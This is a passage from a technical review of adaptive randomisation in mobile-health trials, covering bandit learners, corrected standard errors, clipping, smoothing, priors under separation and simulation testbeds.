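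The causal graph reduces variability only by adding assumptions. The simulator used the same graph, so the simulations did not test what happens if those assumptions are wrong. When Gazi and colleagues wrote their survey, they knew of no deployed online learner that explicitly used such a graph to learn more efficiently.

ADAPT's earlier data are a closer match than those HeartSteps had, since both ADAPT trials involve cardiac rehabilitation patients and similar suggestions. But the earlier trial lasted only 12 weeks, so it cannot show how people respond to suggestions after four or eight months. Simulations of the later weeks therefore depend on the model still holding.

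## The case for keeping randomisation fixed until the trial ends

HeartSteps V2, Oralytics, MiWaves and LowSalt4Life 2 all change their decision rules during the trial. A team can instead set the randomisation probabilities in advance, as in the first HeartSteps trial, keep them fixed until the last participant has finished, and only then work out who should get prompts and when.

If the randomisation probabilities are fixed, there is no model to refit, so no update can fail. Servers can still crash and records can still go missing, but the app does not need a usable new decision rule every night or every week. Trella and colleagues chose a fixed probability of 0.5 as the fallback for Oralytics, so a fixed design is like using the fallback from the first day.

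### A fixed trial in people with high blood pressure

*Impact of Push Notifications on Physical Activity and Sodium Intake* (Golbus, 2026) reports a trial with fixed randomisation, run within myBPmyLife, a six-month study of an app for people with high blood pressure. The analysis covers 287 people who received the app. Four times a day, the software gave each person a 12.5% chance of a notification encouraging activity, a 12.5% chance of one about lower-sodium food, and a 75% chance of neither. The wording depended on things like the weather and the day of the week, but the probabilities never changed. The trial produced 187,517 decision times, about 17 times as many as Oralytics.

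Activity notifications had no detectable effect on steps in the next hour. The estimated ratio of steps with a notification to steps without one was 1.01 (95% confidence interval 0.98 to 1.04), so an average gain of more than about 4%, or 18 steps, is unlikely. Dietary notifications did not detectably change the number of lower-sodium choices that people recorded over the next 24 hours (ratio 0.93, interval 0.83 to 1.04).

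An exploratory analysis found that activity notifications raised step counts by about 4% among people who were less active than average at the start. This finding could support a simple personalised rule, but it was one of several subgroup comparisons and the interval only just excluded zero.

In another exploratory result, dietary notifications nearly doubled use of the app within an hour, but recorded food choices did not detectably change. An online learner rewarded for app openings, as in LowSalt4Life 2, would probably have sent more of those notifications. The food records may understate the effect, since people had to enter their choices in the app and may not have bothered. But with fixed probabilities, Golbus could compare the two outcomes after the trial, whereas an online learner needs a single reward chosen before the trial starts.

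### Learning a rule afterwards

Fixed randomisation still produces data from which a team can learn a personalised rule. To estimate how well some rule d would have done, analysts keep the decisions where the random choice happened to agree with it and weight each reward by one over the probability of that choice:

value of d = average of 1[A = d(s)] × R / P(A).

Because no participant's outcomes affect anyone's randomisation probabilities, participants remain independent and ordinary standard errors apply. Analysts can test many rules on the same data, including ones nobody had thought of when the trial began, although they should check the best-performing rule on data they did not use to choose it.

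Fixed randomisation works best for evaluating immediate effects. To evaluate a rule over ten successive decisions, including any delayed effects, analysts need stretches in which all ten random choices agree with the rule. If each choice has a 0.5 probability of agreeing, that happens in about one of every 1,024 stretches.

Gazi and colleagues treat analysis between deployments as one stage in a repeated cycle of running a system, studying the data and redesigning it. But they also want the system to learn during each deployment, because a rule learned from old data may fit the next group of participants badly. That group may differ from the last one, and health technology can change considerably in the few years between trials.

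### Why adaptive data mislead an ordinary analysis

Suppose a few Oralytics participants happen to brush unusually well after their first prompts. On Sunday the learner raises its estimate of the benefit, and everyone becomes more likely to get a prompt. One person's outcomes have affected other people's treatment, so participants' records are no longer independent.

An ordinary standard error is based on how much participants differ from one another within the trial. Chance effects that shift all participants in the same direction do not add to these differences, so the standard error misses them and can be far too small.

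The trouble is worst when the learner's model is wrong. Bandits assume a stable environment, as *Designing digital health interventions with causal inference and multi-armed bandits* points out, but this assumption rarely holds when people are changing their habits. *Replicable Bandits for Digital Health Interventions* (Zhang, Closser and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two decision times per person. A prompt has no effect at the first and lowers the reward by 0.25 at the second, as if people had tired of prompts. Each reward also has random noise with a standard deviation of 1. At the first decision time, the app sends prompts to a random half of the participants. The learner then pools the results and, in the version worked out here, selects the option that looks better with 90% probability at the second decision time.

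Since the prompt had no effect at first, chance determines which option looks better. In half of all repeats of the trial, prompts look better, about 90% of people get one at the second decision time, and the average reward is −0.25 × 0.9 / 2 = −0.1125. In the other half, about 10% get one and the average reward is −0.0125. The average across all repeats is −0.0625, the same as with a fixed probability of 0.5, but no large trial has an average reward near that value. Recruiting more people doesn't help, because the options don't truly differ at the first decision time, so more data can't show that one is better.

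If we add a comparison group of the same size that gets prompts with a fixed probability of 0.5, the two groups do equally well on average over repeated trials. A standard test at the 5% level should therefore find a difference in 5% of trials, but it does so more often.

| People per group | Trials in which the test finds a difference |
|---|---|
| 100 | 8% |
| 1,000 | 35% |
| 10,000 | Over 99% |

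Larger trials do worse because the standard error shrinks while the gap of 0.05 between the groups remains. Half of these findings favour the learner and half favour the comparison. Each describes its own trial fairly but is a poor guide to what the same algorithm would do in the next one. The error in this example is modest at the size of most app-based trials, but a real learner makes many more decisions per person and so has more opportunities to act on early chance results.

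Thompson sampling has the same flaw in a less abrupt form. When the true effect is zero, the posterior probability that a prompt helps is about equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, no matter how many people take part. Pawel and Held objected to this erratic behaviour in trials of two treatments.

The problem can occur even in a stable environment. Zhang and colleagues also consider a case where the learner and the analyst both fit a straight line to a curved effect. In repeated simulated trials, a coefficient for the effect of prompts was sometimes clearly positive and sometimes clearly negative. Increasing the number of participants from 100,000 to 1,000,000 barely reduced the spread. The problem disappears if the analyst's model is exactly right, which is rare for models of human behaviour.

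In a third simulation, with 50 decision times per person, recent prompts affected later rewards. The learner again strongly favoured whichever option looked better. Ordinary 95% confidence intervals for the average reward contained the true value in 61.1% of trials with 100 people and 23.1% of trials with 1,000. In the larger trials, the true variance of the estimate was about 16 times what the ordinary formula gave. A correlation of about 0.015 between every two participants is enough to cause this, because 1,000 people form about half a million pairs.

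### Correcting the standard error

The most direct reply is to keep the online learner and change the analysis. Zhang, Janson and Murphy (2022), in *Statistical Inference After Adaptive Sampling for Longitudinal Data*, derive a standard error that accounts for pooling. The ordinary calculation, known as a sandwich estimator, starts from each participant's direct pull on the final estimate, ψᵢ, and averages the squares of these pulls. The corrected version, the adaptive sandwich, replaces ψᵢ with

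ψᵢ + Σₜ Cₜφᵢₜ.

Here φᵢₜ is participant i's influence on the learner's weights at update t, and Cₜ converts a change in those weights into a change in the final estimate, through the prompts that everyone receives afterwards. The added term therefore captures each person's indirect influence through other people's treatment. It changes the estimate's standard error but not the estimate itself.

The test of the method used simulated trials with 50 decision times per person, in which both the learner and the analysis wrongly ignored the effect of recent prompts. The learner used a smooth curve to turn the estimated benefit of a prompt into a probability of sending one, kept between 0.1 and 0.9. A steeper curve made the learner react more strongly to the same evidence. The table shows how often 95% intervals for the effect of a prompt contained the true value.

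| Effect of recent prompts | Learner's curve | People | Ordinary interval | Corrected interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Gentle | 50 | 93.7% | 97.0% |
| Weak | Steep | 50 | 75.8% | 95.4% |
| Strong | Gentle | 50 | 86.7% | 95.2% |
| Strong | Steep | 50 | 54.9% | 90.9% |
| Strong | Steep | 500 | 45.9% | 95.3% |

The correction works well and does not require the learner's model to be right. It falls somewhat short in the hardest case with 50 people, because the theory describes what happens as the number of participants grows. The share of intervals that miss the true effect would equal the false-positive rate only if that effect were zero, so these percentages are not false-positive rates.

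The method also requires the learner to settle on stable weights as the trial gets larger, keep every probability away from zero, and change its probabilities smoothly as its estimates change. This excludes a learner that jumps from 10% to 90% when an estimate crosses zero. The 2022 paper does not cover estimators that use the randomisation probabilities, which it leaves to future work. This gap is important because the usual analysis of a micro-randomised trial, including the hypertension trial's, centres and weights each action by its probability.

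### Limits that preserve power

An online learner that sends prompts nearly always or nearly never can also leave too little data to compare prompting with not prompting. In *Power Constrained Bandits*, Yao, Brunskill and colleagues (2020) calculate how tightly to clip the prompting probabilities so that the trial keeps a chosen level of power (the probability of detecting a real effect).

If a prompt adds the same benefit δ in every context, their condition reduces to

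π(1 − π) ≥ Δ, where Δ = cσ² / (NTδ²).

N is the number of participants, T is the number of decision times per participant, and σ² is the noise variance. The constant c is about 7.85 for 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate. The left side is largest at π = 0.5, where a decision is most informative, and falls to zero as π approaches 0 or 1. Solving for π gives the limits (1 ± √(1 − 4Δ)) / 2.

With 79 participants, 140 decision times each and the Oralytics noise variance of 3,878, a trial could let the randomisation probability range from 0.13 to 0.87 and still have 80% power to detect a benefit of 5 seconds of brushing. For a benefit of 4 seconds, the range would have to narrow to between 0.22 and 0.78. For 3 seconds, Δ exceeds 0.25, so even a fixed probability of 0.5 would give less than 80% power, and the trial would need more people.

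The guarantee holds for any learner that stays within the limits, even one designed to make the effect as hard to detect as possible. But the team must guess δ and σ² before the trial, and the model of how the effect varies with context must be correct. In simulations based on HeartSteps, with 20 people over 90 days, clipped learners reached the intended 80% power when these guesses were right. When the analysis left out a key feature of the effect, one learner's power fell to about 40%.

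Yao and colleagues also report that, when there was no true effect, some of their simulated trials had false-positive rates slightly above the intended 5%. They attribute this to the small number of participants, which makes the estimated variance too low, and suggest standard small-sample corrections.

We can infer little about a pooled learner from those rates, because Yao and colleagues ran a separate learner for each person. They did so partly because people join a trial at different times, which complicates any analysis of shared data. The Oralytics team cites their work as a reason for clipping, but its learner pools everyone's data, so the proof does not directly apply. The analysis must deal separately with the links between participants.

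### Smoothing the decision rule

Clipping also does little to make a learner behave similarly from one trial to the next. If the true effect is zero, Thompson sampling clipped to between 0.2 and 0.8 may end one trial at 0.2 and an identical one at 0.8. The smooth curve in Oralytics addresses this, an approach called smoothed action selection. The learner converts each plausible benefit x into a probability with the function

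ρ(x) = L_min + (L_max − L_min) / [1 + c·exp(−bx)]ᵏ

and averages the result over the posterior. L_min and L_max are the clipping limits, b sets how steep the curve is, and c and k set its position and shape. (This c is unrelated to the constant in the power calculation.) Ordinary Thompson sampling uses the same average, but with a function that jumps from 0 to 1 at x = 0.

The table compares the two for limits of 0.2 and 0.8. The other constants are illustrative, with c and k equal to 1 and b equal to 0.2 per second of brushing.

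| Estimated benefit | Posterior standard deviation | Clipped Thompson sampling | Smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 second | 1 second | 0.20 | 0.47 |
| 1 second | 1 second | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| −0.1 seconds | 0.1 seconds | 0.20 | 0.497 |
| 0.1 seconds | 0.1 seconds | 0.80 | 0.503 |
| 5 seconds | 1 second | 0.80 | 0.64 |

The first two rows could come from two repeats of the same trial in which prompts do nothing. Clipped Thompson sampling gives participants very different prompt probabilities in the two trials, while the smoothed learner gives them similar ones. With 100 times as much data, as in the next two rows, the smoothed probabilities are even closer together and the clipped ones do not change. A team can also use c to set the probability of a prompt when there is no effect. Raising c from 1 to 3 would lower that probability from 0.5 to 0.35, so the app would stay silent more often than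 not.

Zhang and colleagues call a bandit replicable if its probabilities in independent repeats of a trial become arbitrarily close as the number of participants grows. They prove that if a replicable bandit keeps exploring enough, many standard estimates settle on a single value even when the models are wrong. The curve that sets the probabilities must not become steeper as data accumulate, or it turns back into a jump. The proof also assumes that everyone joins at once. Most trials recruit gradually, and the researchers expect the result to extend to them but have not shown this.

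Smoothing lowers the average reward. In the last row of the table, the learner sends prompts only 64% of the time, even though its estimated probability that they help is close to 1. In the simulation with 50 decision times and 1,000 people, the average reward was 0.46 for the learner that jumps, 0.213 for one with a smooth curve and 0.049 for a fixed probability of 0.5. Smoothing kept only about 40% of the gain over fixed randomisation, but 95.5% of the corrected confidence intervals contained the true value.

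In simulations based on the Oralytics pilot, with 100 people and 140 decision times each, using the smooth curve made little difference. Average brushing quality was 94.0 seconds with it and 94.1 without it, and ordinary confidence intervals worked well in both cases. This is reassuring for trials like Oralytics, but a team cannot be sure beforehand that its own trial will be like that. Smoothing seems to offer protection with little loss of benefit in such trials, but with a greater loss where prompts have large effects.

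### What participants give up

People in a fixed trial help to produce a better rule without benefiting from it themselves. How much they lose depends on the size of the effect. If every prompt adds 5 seconds of brushing, a fixed probability of 0.5 adds an average of 2.5 seconds per decision. A learning algorithm capped at 0.8 would add 4 seconds if it prompted at that probability from the first day. The loss is therefore at most 1.5 seconds per decision, and less in practice because a real algorithm needs time to estimate the effect.

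Fixed randomisation gives up more benefit when the better option varies by context. If prompts add 10 seconds in half of all contexts and take away 10 in the rest, randomising at a fixed probability of 0.5 produces no average gain. A learner that always gave the better option an 80% chance would gain 3 seconds per decision. In the HeartSteps simulations by Yao and colleagues, a fixed probability of 0.5 gave the highest power and the lowest average reward.

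In the hypertension trial, the notifications had no detectable average benefit, but they did interrupt participants. People received an estimated 0.8 notifications a day, and many stayed for the full six months. A learning algorithm that rewarded steps and penalised burden could have sent fewer activity notifications to people who did not respond, though clipping would have kept some coming. It might also have sent fewer to people whose early responses were poor only by chance.

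A fixed trial also leaves the learner untested. A team that intends to release an app that keeps learning needs to know how the app and its learner perform together, including the learner's mistakes. Zhang and colleagues describe plans for a later Oralytics trial that would compare usual dental care alone with usual care plus the app and its learner. A team that waits until the end of a trial to learn a fixed rule also needs a second trial to test it, and by then the people who supplied the data will have left the study.

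## Whether weakly informative priors prevent breakdown

The LowSalt4Life 2 rules for adding terms reduce the risk of separation, but a context can pass them and still predict the outcome perfectly. The team therefore also used weakly informative default priors, which rule out extreme coefficients without encoding detailed knowledge of the problem. Gonzalez and colleagues write in their introduction that these priors ensure the algorithm will "always give answers". Their conclusion claims only that the design reduced the risk that the model would break, which is easier to defend.

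### Six prompts and six app openings

Suppose the app sends a participant six prompts on weekend evenings, and the participant opens the app every time. Let θ be the log-odds of opening it in that context, so the probability is p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). The likelihood of the data is p⁶, and the slope of its logarithm is 6/(1 + e^θ). This slope is positive for every θ, so a larger θ always fits better and ordinary logistic regression has no finite estimate of θ.

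Standard software may print a number anyway. *A weakly informative default prior distribution for logistic and other regression models* (Gelman, Jakulin and colleagues, 2008) describes a regression on data from homeless people with HIV in which one coefficient was −20.99 with a standard error of 888.74. The program warned of a problem, but the size of such an estimate depends mainly on when the program stops searching. An unattended learner could use that estimate to set a randomisation probability.

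A prior centred on zero pulls θ back. A normal prior with standard deviation s adds −θ/s² to the slope, so the posterior mode, the most probable value of θ, solves

6/(1 + e^θ) = θ/s².

A Cauchy prior has a similar bell shape but much heavier tails, meaning that it gives very large values far more probability. With scale s, the mode solves

6/(1 + e^θ) = 2θ/(s² + θ²).

| Prior for θ | Posterior mode | Probability of opening at the mode |
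|---|---|---|
| None | Infinite | 1 |
| Cauchy, scale 2.5 | 2.64 | 0.93 |
| Normal, standard deviation 2.5 | 2.60 | 0.93 |
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 1.29 | 0.78 |
| Normal, standard deviation 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.54 |

All four priors give finite estimates, but the estimates differ widely. The narrowest prior largely overrides the data, because at its estimate of 0.54, six openings out of six would happen only about once in 40 tries. The shape of the prior hardly affects the mode, since the Cauchy and the normal prior of similar width give almost the same value.

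### The default prior and how it treats interactions

Gelman and colleagues wanted a prior that an analyst could apply to any logistic regression without thinking hard about the subject. They first put the input variables on a common scale. They shift each yes-or-no variable to have a mean of zero, keeping its two values one unit apart. For example, if 10% of decisions fall on weekends, the weekend variable becomes 0.9 on weekends and −0.1 on weekdays. They shift and rescale each numerical variable to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.5, which is the standard deviation of an evenly split yes-or-no variable.

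Each coefficient then gets a Cauchy prior centred on zero with a scale of 2.5, because a single variable seldom shifts the log-odds by as much as 5. A shift that large would turn a 1% chance into roughly an even one. The constant gets a scale of 10, because the outcome may be very rare or very common. In the simplest model, the prior acts much like adding half a success and half a failure to the data. Six openings out of six become 6.5 out of 7, or 0.93, in line with the table.

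This is a weak restriction. A Cauchy distribution with scale 2.5 puts about 30% of its probability beyond ±5 and 16% beyond ±10. Gelman and colleagues compared priors on 45 public datasets with between 23 and 8,124 cases, fitting each model to four fifths of the data and predicting the rest. A Cauchy prior with scale 0.75 predicted best on average, but they recommended 2.5 because they wanted the default to contain less information than they had. Ordinary logistic regression predicted badly because it occasionally produced extreme estimates. The best prior varied between datasets.

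The comparison supports using some prior rather than none, but LowSalt4Life 2 needs more from the method than Gelman and colleagues tested. They evaluated predictions from the posterior mode, whereas Thompson sampling needs the whole posterior. They also designed the default prior for non-hierarchical models, while LowSalt4Life 2 has parameters for each participant as well as shared ones. Finally, the rescaling depends on the data, so in an online learner the prior's meaning would shift slightly at every update. Gelman and colleagues thought this dependence could cause difficulties in very small samples. A trial team could avoid the shift by fixing the rescaling values before the trial.

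The rescaling also usefully limits the influence of interactions when every coefficient has the same prior. A centred, evenly split yes-or-no variable takes the values ±1/2, so the product of two such variables is ±1/4 and the product of three is ±1/8. A two-way interaction therefore shifts the log-odds only half as much as a main effect with the same coefficient, and a three-way interaction only a quarter as much.

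LowSalt4Life 2 also shrinks interactions more strongly than main effects, and it uses the same priors for the shared and the personal parameters. Gonzalez and colleagues do not report how wide these priors were. An appendix to their paper lists standard deviations of 1, 0.25, 0.0625 and 0.0156 for successive orders of interaction, but the team used those to draw the true coefficients for its simulated participants, and the trial's own priors may have been wider or narrower.

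### A posterior that exists but is hard to sample

The likelihood of yes-or-no data never exceeds 1, so multiplying it by a proper prior (one whose total probability is 1) gives a function with a finite area. Dividing by that area gives a proper posterior. The claim that the algorithm always gives an answer is correct in this sense, even under complete separation.

However, a learner also has to compute something from the posterior. Gelman and colleagues search for the mode by repeated weighted least squares, treating the prior as one extra row of data for each coefficient. These rows guarantee that every least-squares step has a unique solution, much as the prior does in the Oralytics update. LowSalt4Life 2 instead draws samples by Markov chain Monte Carlo, and a proper posterior does not guarantee that the chains will mix.

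For the six openings, the likelihood is almost flat at 1 when θ is large, so under a Cauchy prior the posterior density falls only as fast as 1/θ². The posterior mean does not exist, because it depends on the area under θ × 1/θ² = 1/θ, and that area grows without limit. With a scale of 2.5, the posterior mode is 2.64, but about half of the posterior lies above 5 and about 27% lies above 10, where the participant would open the app more than 99.99% of the time. Under the normal prior with standard deviation 2.5, the posterior mean is about 3.1 and the chance that θ exceeds 10 is less than one in 5,000.

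Ghosh, Li and Mitra (2015), in *On the Use of Cauchy Prior Distributions for Bayesian Logistic Regression*, show that in larger models with independent Cauchy priors, the posterior mean of a coefficient fails to exist exactly when its variable can separate the outcomes without the constant or any other variable.

Centring a variable can determine whether the posterior mean exists. Suppose, adapting their example to an app, that a participant opens the app at all 50 weekend decisions and at 25 of 50 weekday decisions. If the weekend variable is 0 on weekdays and 1 on weekends, raising its coefficient never worsens the fit, so the posterior mean does not exist. After centring, the values are −0.5 and 0.5. Raising only this coefficient now lowers the predicted probability on weekdays, which worsens the fit to the 25 weekday openings, so the mean exists.

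Sampling can be slow even when the mean exists. Ghosh, Li and Mitra simulated 30 observations with one predictor and a constant, then drew a million samples with a Gibbs sampler, which updates groups of unknowns in turn. When the predictor alone separated the outcomes, the running average of its coefficient diverged under Cauchy priors, and the average for the constant had not settled after a million draws. Stan, a statistical program that uses a different sampler, gave warnings on the same data. In a second dataset, separation also required the constant, so both means existed, but successive Gibbs draws were so similar that the sampler explored the posterior extremely slowly. With normal priors, the Gibbs sampler worked well on both datasets.

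This affects the sampling software more than the Thompson sampling decision. Suppose the learner knows that the participant opens the app half the time without a prompt, so that θ is also the benefit of a prompt. Thompson sampling uses only the probability that θ is above zero, which exists even if the mean does not. That probability is about 0.998 under the Cauchy prior and 0.996 under the normal prior of the same width. LowSalt4Life 2 would cap both at 0.95, so the heavy tails would not change the decision. But they could stop the chains from mixing, which the team counts as a breakdown.

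### Which remedies suit a trial

Ghosh, Li and Mitra recommend normal priors when the data contain separation, or a Student-t prior with seven degrees of freedom for analysts who want somewhat heavier tails. They compared both with a Cauchy prior on heart scan data, fitting a model to 80 patients and predicting the diagnoses of 187 others. For one of the variables involved in separation, the average coefficient was 10.0 under the Cauchy prior, 3.2 under the Student-t prior and 2.7 under the normal prior. The prediction error rates were 27%, 26% and 25%, respectively. On a diabetes dataset without separation, predictions were almost equally good under all three priors.

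These results seem to conflict with those of Gelman and colleagues, who found that Cauchy priors beat normal ones on average. But they averaged over 45 datasets rather than focusing on separation, and they scored only the posterior mode. A normal prior seems safer for a learner that must sample, without supervision, from a posterior fitted to small, patchy data, though it shrinks truly large coefficients more than a Cauchy prior does.

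A better sampler also helps. In the second simulated dataset, Stan's No-U-Turn Sampler, which makes long moves across the posterior and stops when its path starts to double back, mixed far better than the Gibbs sampler. Gonzalez and colleagues also used the No-U-Turn Sampler in their simulations, so slow Gibbs sampling did not cause their problem. But no sampler can make the posterior's tails lighter, and if the model gives a coefficient a large chance of being above 10, a good sampler will reach those values sooner.

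A team could also skip sampling and approximate the posterior using its mode and the curvature around it, which supplies the measure of uncertainty that Thompson sampling needs. For the six openings and the normal prior with standard deviation 2.5, this approximation gives a 0.97 probability that the prompt helps, compared with the exact 0.996. Both are above the cap, so the error would do no harm here. It could matter in less clear-cut contexts, but a team could test a fast method in many more simulated trials. Gonzalez and colleagues suggest approximate Bayesian methods for future work.

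We do not know how much protection the priors gave LowSalt4Life 2, because the paper doesn't compare how often the model failed with these priors and with others. Gelman and colleagues also raise the objection that their own method always gives an estimate, which can hide a near-total lack of information in the data and give users a false sense of security. They reply that an analyst can also fit the model without a prior, and that ignoring a variable because it predicts too well would waste information. This reply suits an analyst better than software that runs overnight, unless the team also programs the fit without a prior.

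### How long a strong prior can hide an interaction

A narrow prior prevents breakdown by requiring strong evidence to move an estimate far from the prior mean, and a trial may end before it has collected that much evidence. Under the same precision weighting as before, the data get a weight of about s²/(s² + v), where s is the coefficient's prior standard deviation and v is the squared standard error from the data alone.

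One example is an interaction between prompts and weekends. If half of all decisions fall on weekends and the app sends prompts 80% of the time, the two combinations with a prompt each contain 40% of the N decisions, and the two without each contain 10%. If participants open the app half the time, each combination adds 4 divided by its number of decisions to v, so v = 100/N. With s = 0.25, the data and the prior have equal weight when 100/N = 0.0625, which takes 1,600 decisions.

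The table gives the same calculation for other terms. The narrower priors use the standard deviations from the LowSalt4Life 2 simulations as an illustration.

| Term | Decisions needed if every prior has a standard deviation of 1 | Standard deviation that narrows with order | Decisions needed with that prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 25 | 1 | 25 |
| Prompt × context variable | 100 | 0.25 | 1,600 |
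| Prompt × pair of context variables | 400 | 0.0625 | 102,400 |

At three decisions a week, each participant supplies about 78 decisions in six months, and the roughly 100 people assigned to the learner supply about 7,800. If weekends raise the log-odds benefit of a prompt by 0.5, the size Gonzalez and colleagues used in one of their simulated settings, the model would estimate an average increase of 0.04 from 150 pooled decisions, which is about what the trial might have at its first update. With all 7,800, it would estimate 0.42, but that would come too late for many of the participants.

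The estimates would barely reflect how one person differs from the group at any point in the trial. If a participant responded to weekend prompts better than the group did, by the same 0.5, their 78 decisions would move the personal estimate by only about 0.02. Even at the end of the trial, the pooled data would get a weight of about 7% in estimating an interaction between prompts and a pair of context variables, so the estimate would reflect little of it.

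This trade-off is sensible if such interactions are usually tiny, because most of the large ones that appear in small samples are then noise. If the trial is meant to find out when prompts work, though, the trade-off is a poor one. A fit that finishes without an error does not show whether the trade-off was sensible.

### What the prior does to exploration

A prior affects only the estimates in an ordinary analysis, but in Thompson sampling it also affects which actions the app tries and therefore which data are available for the next update.

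A narrow prior on the overall benefit of prompts keeps the randomisation probability closer to one half, so the learner explores more. After the six openings, with the same assumption about unprompted use, the learner would send a prompt with probability 0.98 if the prior standard deviation were 1 and 0.76 if it were 0.25.

A narrow prior on interactions carries the learner's confidence over from familiar contexts to ones it has rarely seen. Suppose the average benefit of a prompt has a posterior mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.2, and the app meets a context with no data. The interaction for that context still has its prior, with mean 0 and standard deviation s, so the probability of sending a prompt is Φ(0.4/√(0.04 + s²)). This is 0.65 if s is 1, 0.89 if s is 0.25 and 0.97 if s is 0.0625. With the narrower priors, the app rarely withholds a prompt in the new context, so the learner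 gets little of the data it would need to discover that the context is different.

Theory confirms that Thompson sampling can be sensitive to a bad prior. *Contextual Thompson Sampling via Generation of Missing Data* (2025) notes that standard regret guarantees assume diffuse priors, which make the learner try every action often enough. If the prior makes the best action look unlikely to be best, the learner may try it too rarely, and in the worst cases its average regret per decision never falls to zero.

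In *On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling*, Liu and Li (2015) quantify how the prior affects total regret in the special case where it gives the true model probability p. Over T decisions, regret grows at most in proportion to √(T/p) when the prior is poor and √((1 − p)T) when it is good. Cutting p from 0.25 to 0.01 makes the first bound five times as large. A normal prior on a coefficient has no direct equivalent of p, because it gives zero probability to any single value.

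*Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data* (2024) gives a bound that applies more naturally to the width of a prior. With two actions, the average regret per decision is at most

√(0.69/T) + √D,

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly the learner's prior describes the real distribution of effects. The first term shrinks as the trial gets longer, but the second does not. If both distributions are normal with mean zero, D is about 6.1 when the prior is four times too narrow and 0.9 when it is four times too wide. The bound is too loose to predict the loss in a real trial, but it suggests that a team unsure of the right width should lean towards a wider prior. That advice pulls against the need to prevent breakdown.

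Clipping limits the harm from a bad prior by keeping both actions in use, but the algorithm may still be slow to learn from the data.

### Priors built from earlier trials

A team can base its prior on an earlier trial's findings instead of using a general-purpose default. Liao and colleagues did this for HeartSteps V2, using data from the first HeartSteps trial and much the same method as the Oralytics team. If a feature's effect was not statistically significant in the first trial, they set its prior mean to zero and halved its standard deviation. The first trial had not recorded app use, so they gave that feature a prior mean of zero and a standard deviation equal to the average of the others.

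This uses shrinkage for the same purpose as the LowSalt4Life 2 priors, but it bases the amount of shrinkage on data about similar suggestions. It can also turn a lack of evidence into a lasting assumption, because the first trial had only 37 participants and a real effect could have missed statistical significance. Halving the standard deviation makes the prior four times as precise, so it takes four times as many observations from a new participant to outweigh it.

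The new participants may also differ from the old ones, as when HeartSteps moved from healthy adults to people with raised blood pressure. MiWaves differed more from the trial that supplied its priors. Ghosh and colleagues took them from SARA, whose messages encouraged people to complete surveys, not to use less cannabis. SARA also had one decision time a day instead of two, and participants reported their daily cannabis use only at the end of each week, when they may have remembered it poorly. The researchers could therefore learn more from SARA's data about how often young people engage with an app than about how well the MiWaves messages would work.

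A learner is slow to correct a confident prior that comes from the wrong population. Suppose an earlier trial suggests that prompts add 0.4 to the reward, with a standard deviation of 0.2, but in the new population they subtract 0.2. If the reward has a noise standard deviation of 2, a learner that sent prompts at even odds would need about 800 decisions for its estimate to fall to zero on average. Thompson sampling would take longer, because the prior leads it to send prompts nearly every time at first, so it learns less from each decision. It would need about 1,050 decisions if the team capped the probability of a prompt at 0.8, and about 1,700 with a cap of 0.95. A learner that pooled data from a whole trial could get that many decisions, but a separate learner for each person could not, since each person in the HeartSteps V2 pilot had only about 100 usable decision times.

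A default prior centred on zero would avoid starting in the wrong direction. But the learner would start at even odds when the earlier trial was right too, and the data are so noisy that 100 decisions would often not settle the direction of the effect. A compromise is to keep the earlier estimate and widen the prior around it. Doubling the standard deviation to 0.4 would cut the 800 decisions to 200, and the learner would still start by sending prompts 84% of the time before clipping.

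A Student-t prior is another way to hedge against the new population turning out to be different. It has heavier tails than a normal prior, so it pulls estimates toward its center less when the data disagree strongly with it. This weaker pull causes trouble under separation, where the data cannot determine how large a coefficient is and only the prior limits it. A Student-t prior with seven degrees of freedom is a reasonable compromise for a logistic model. Separation does not arise in a linear model such as the one in HeartSteps V2, but with a Student-t prior the team could no longer use the exact formula that makes its updates so reliable.

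## Whether testing, monitoring and fallbacks can contain a failure

No prior can rule out every breakdown. LowSalt4Life 2 needed about 200 model fits. If each fit independently had a 1% chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure during the trial would be 87%. A team that wants a complex model therefore has to test for faults before launch, monitor for them during the trial, and decide in advance what the app will do when the learner stops working.

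### Testing on simulated participants

A simulation testbed lets a team run whole trials in software, using artificial participants built from earlier data. Ghosh and colleagues recommend varying what the team cannot know in advance: the size of prompt effects, how much people differ, how far behaviour drifts, and how often data arrive late or not at all. Each combination defines one environment, and the team looks for a learning algorithm that performs acceptably across these environments, as the Oralytics and MiWaves teams did.

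Simulation results are useful only if the simulated people resemble real ones. For ADAPT, Liu and colleagues simulated each of their 28 participants 100 times and counted how many of the person's real measurements fell within the middle 95% of the simulated values. On average, 92.7% of the weekly questionnaire scores and 89.9% of the step counts in the four hours after a decision fell within that range.

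Those figures are close to 95%, but the team had fitted the simulator to the same 28 people, so they don't show whether it can predict new data. The check would also barely detect errors in the simulated effects of prompts. If a prompt raised an outcome by 0.2 standard deviations and a simulator left this out entirely, its 95% intervals would still contain 94.5% of the measurements taken after a prompt. Liu and colleagues allowed for this uncertainty by also building environments with weaker and stronger effects.

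The choice of participants also matters. Of the 43 people who completed the earlier trial's active phase, the team excluded eight who had too little data and seven whose scores were already near the maximum. People with patchy data are the most likely to cause problems for a live learner. The simulator includes missed surveys but does not fully reproduce delays in the tracker and app data.

The effects of prompts are the hardest part of a simulation to get right. Trella and colleagues had to guess them for the first Oralytics testbed. If a wrong guess happens to favor one learning algorithm, running more simulated trials only makes the wrong choice of algorithm look more certain.

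Simulating participants tests the learner's decisions but not the servers that carry them out. Ghosh and colleagues therefore recommend streaming artificial data through the complete system and then running a small supervised pilot, which can expose late messages and sensor dropouts.

### A digital twin for HeartSteps

*A Diffusion-Model Subpopulation Digital Twin for Mobile Health Deployment* (Xu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) provides a more realistic testbed. A digital twin is a simulation that a team keeps updating with data from a real system and uses to guide decisions about that system. This one represents a group of people rather than a single patient. It is a diffusion model that generates realistic weeks of hourly step counts by starting with random noise and gradually removing it.

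The team built the twin in three stages. They first trained it on everyday walking patterns from 1,507 people in All of Us, a national US study whose participants wore activity trackers but received no suggestions. They then adjusted 1.6% of the model's parameters using two HeartSteps trials in Seattle, to teach it how suggestions change activity. Finally, they shifted its output towards a forecast of the next trial's average steps at each hour of the day. A scientist who knows the new population would normally supply that forecast, but in this test a language model did.

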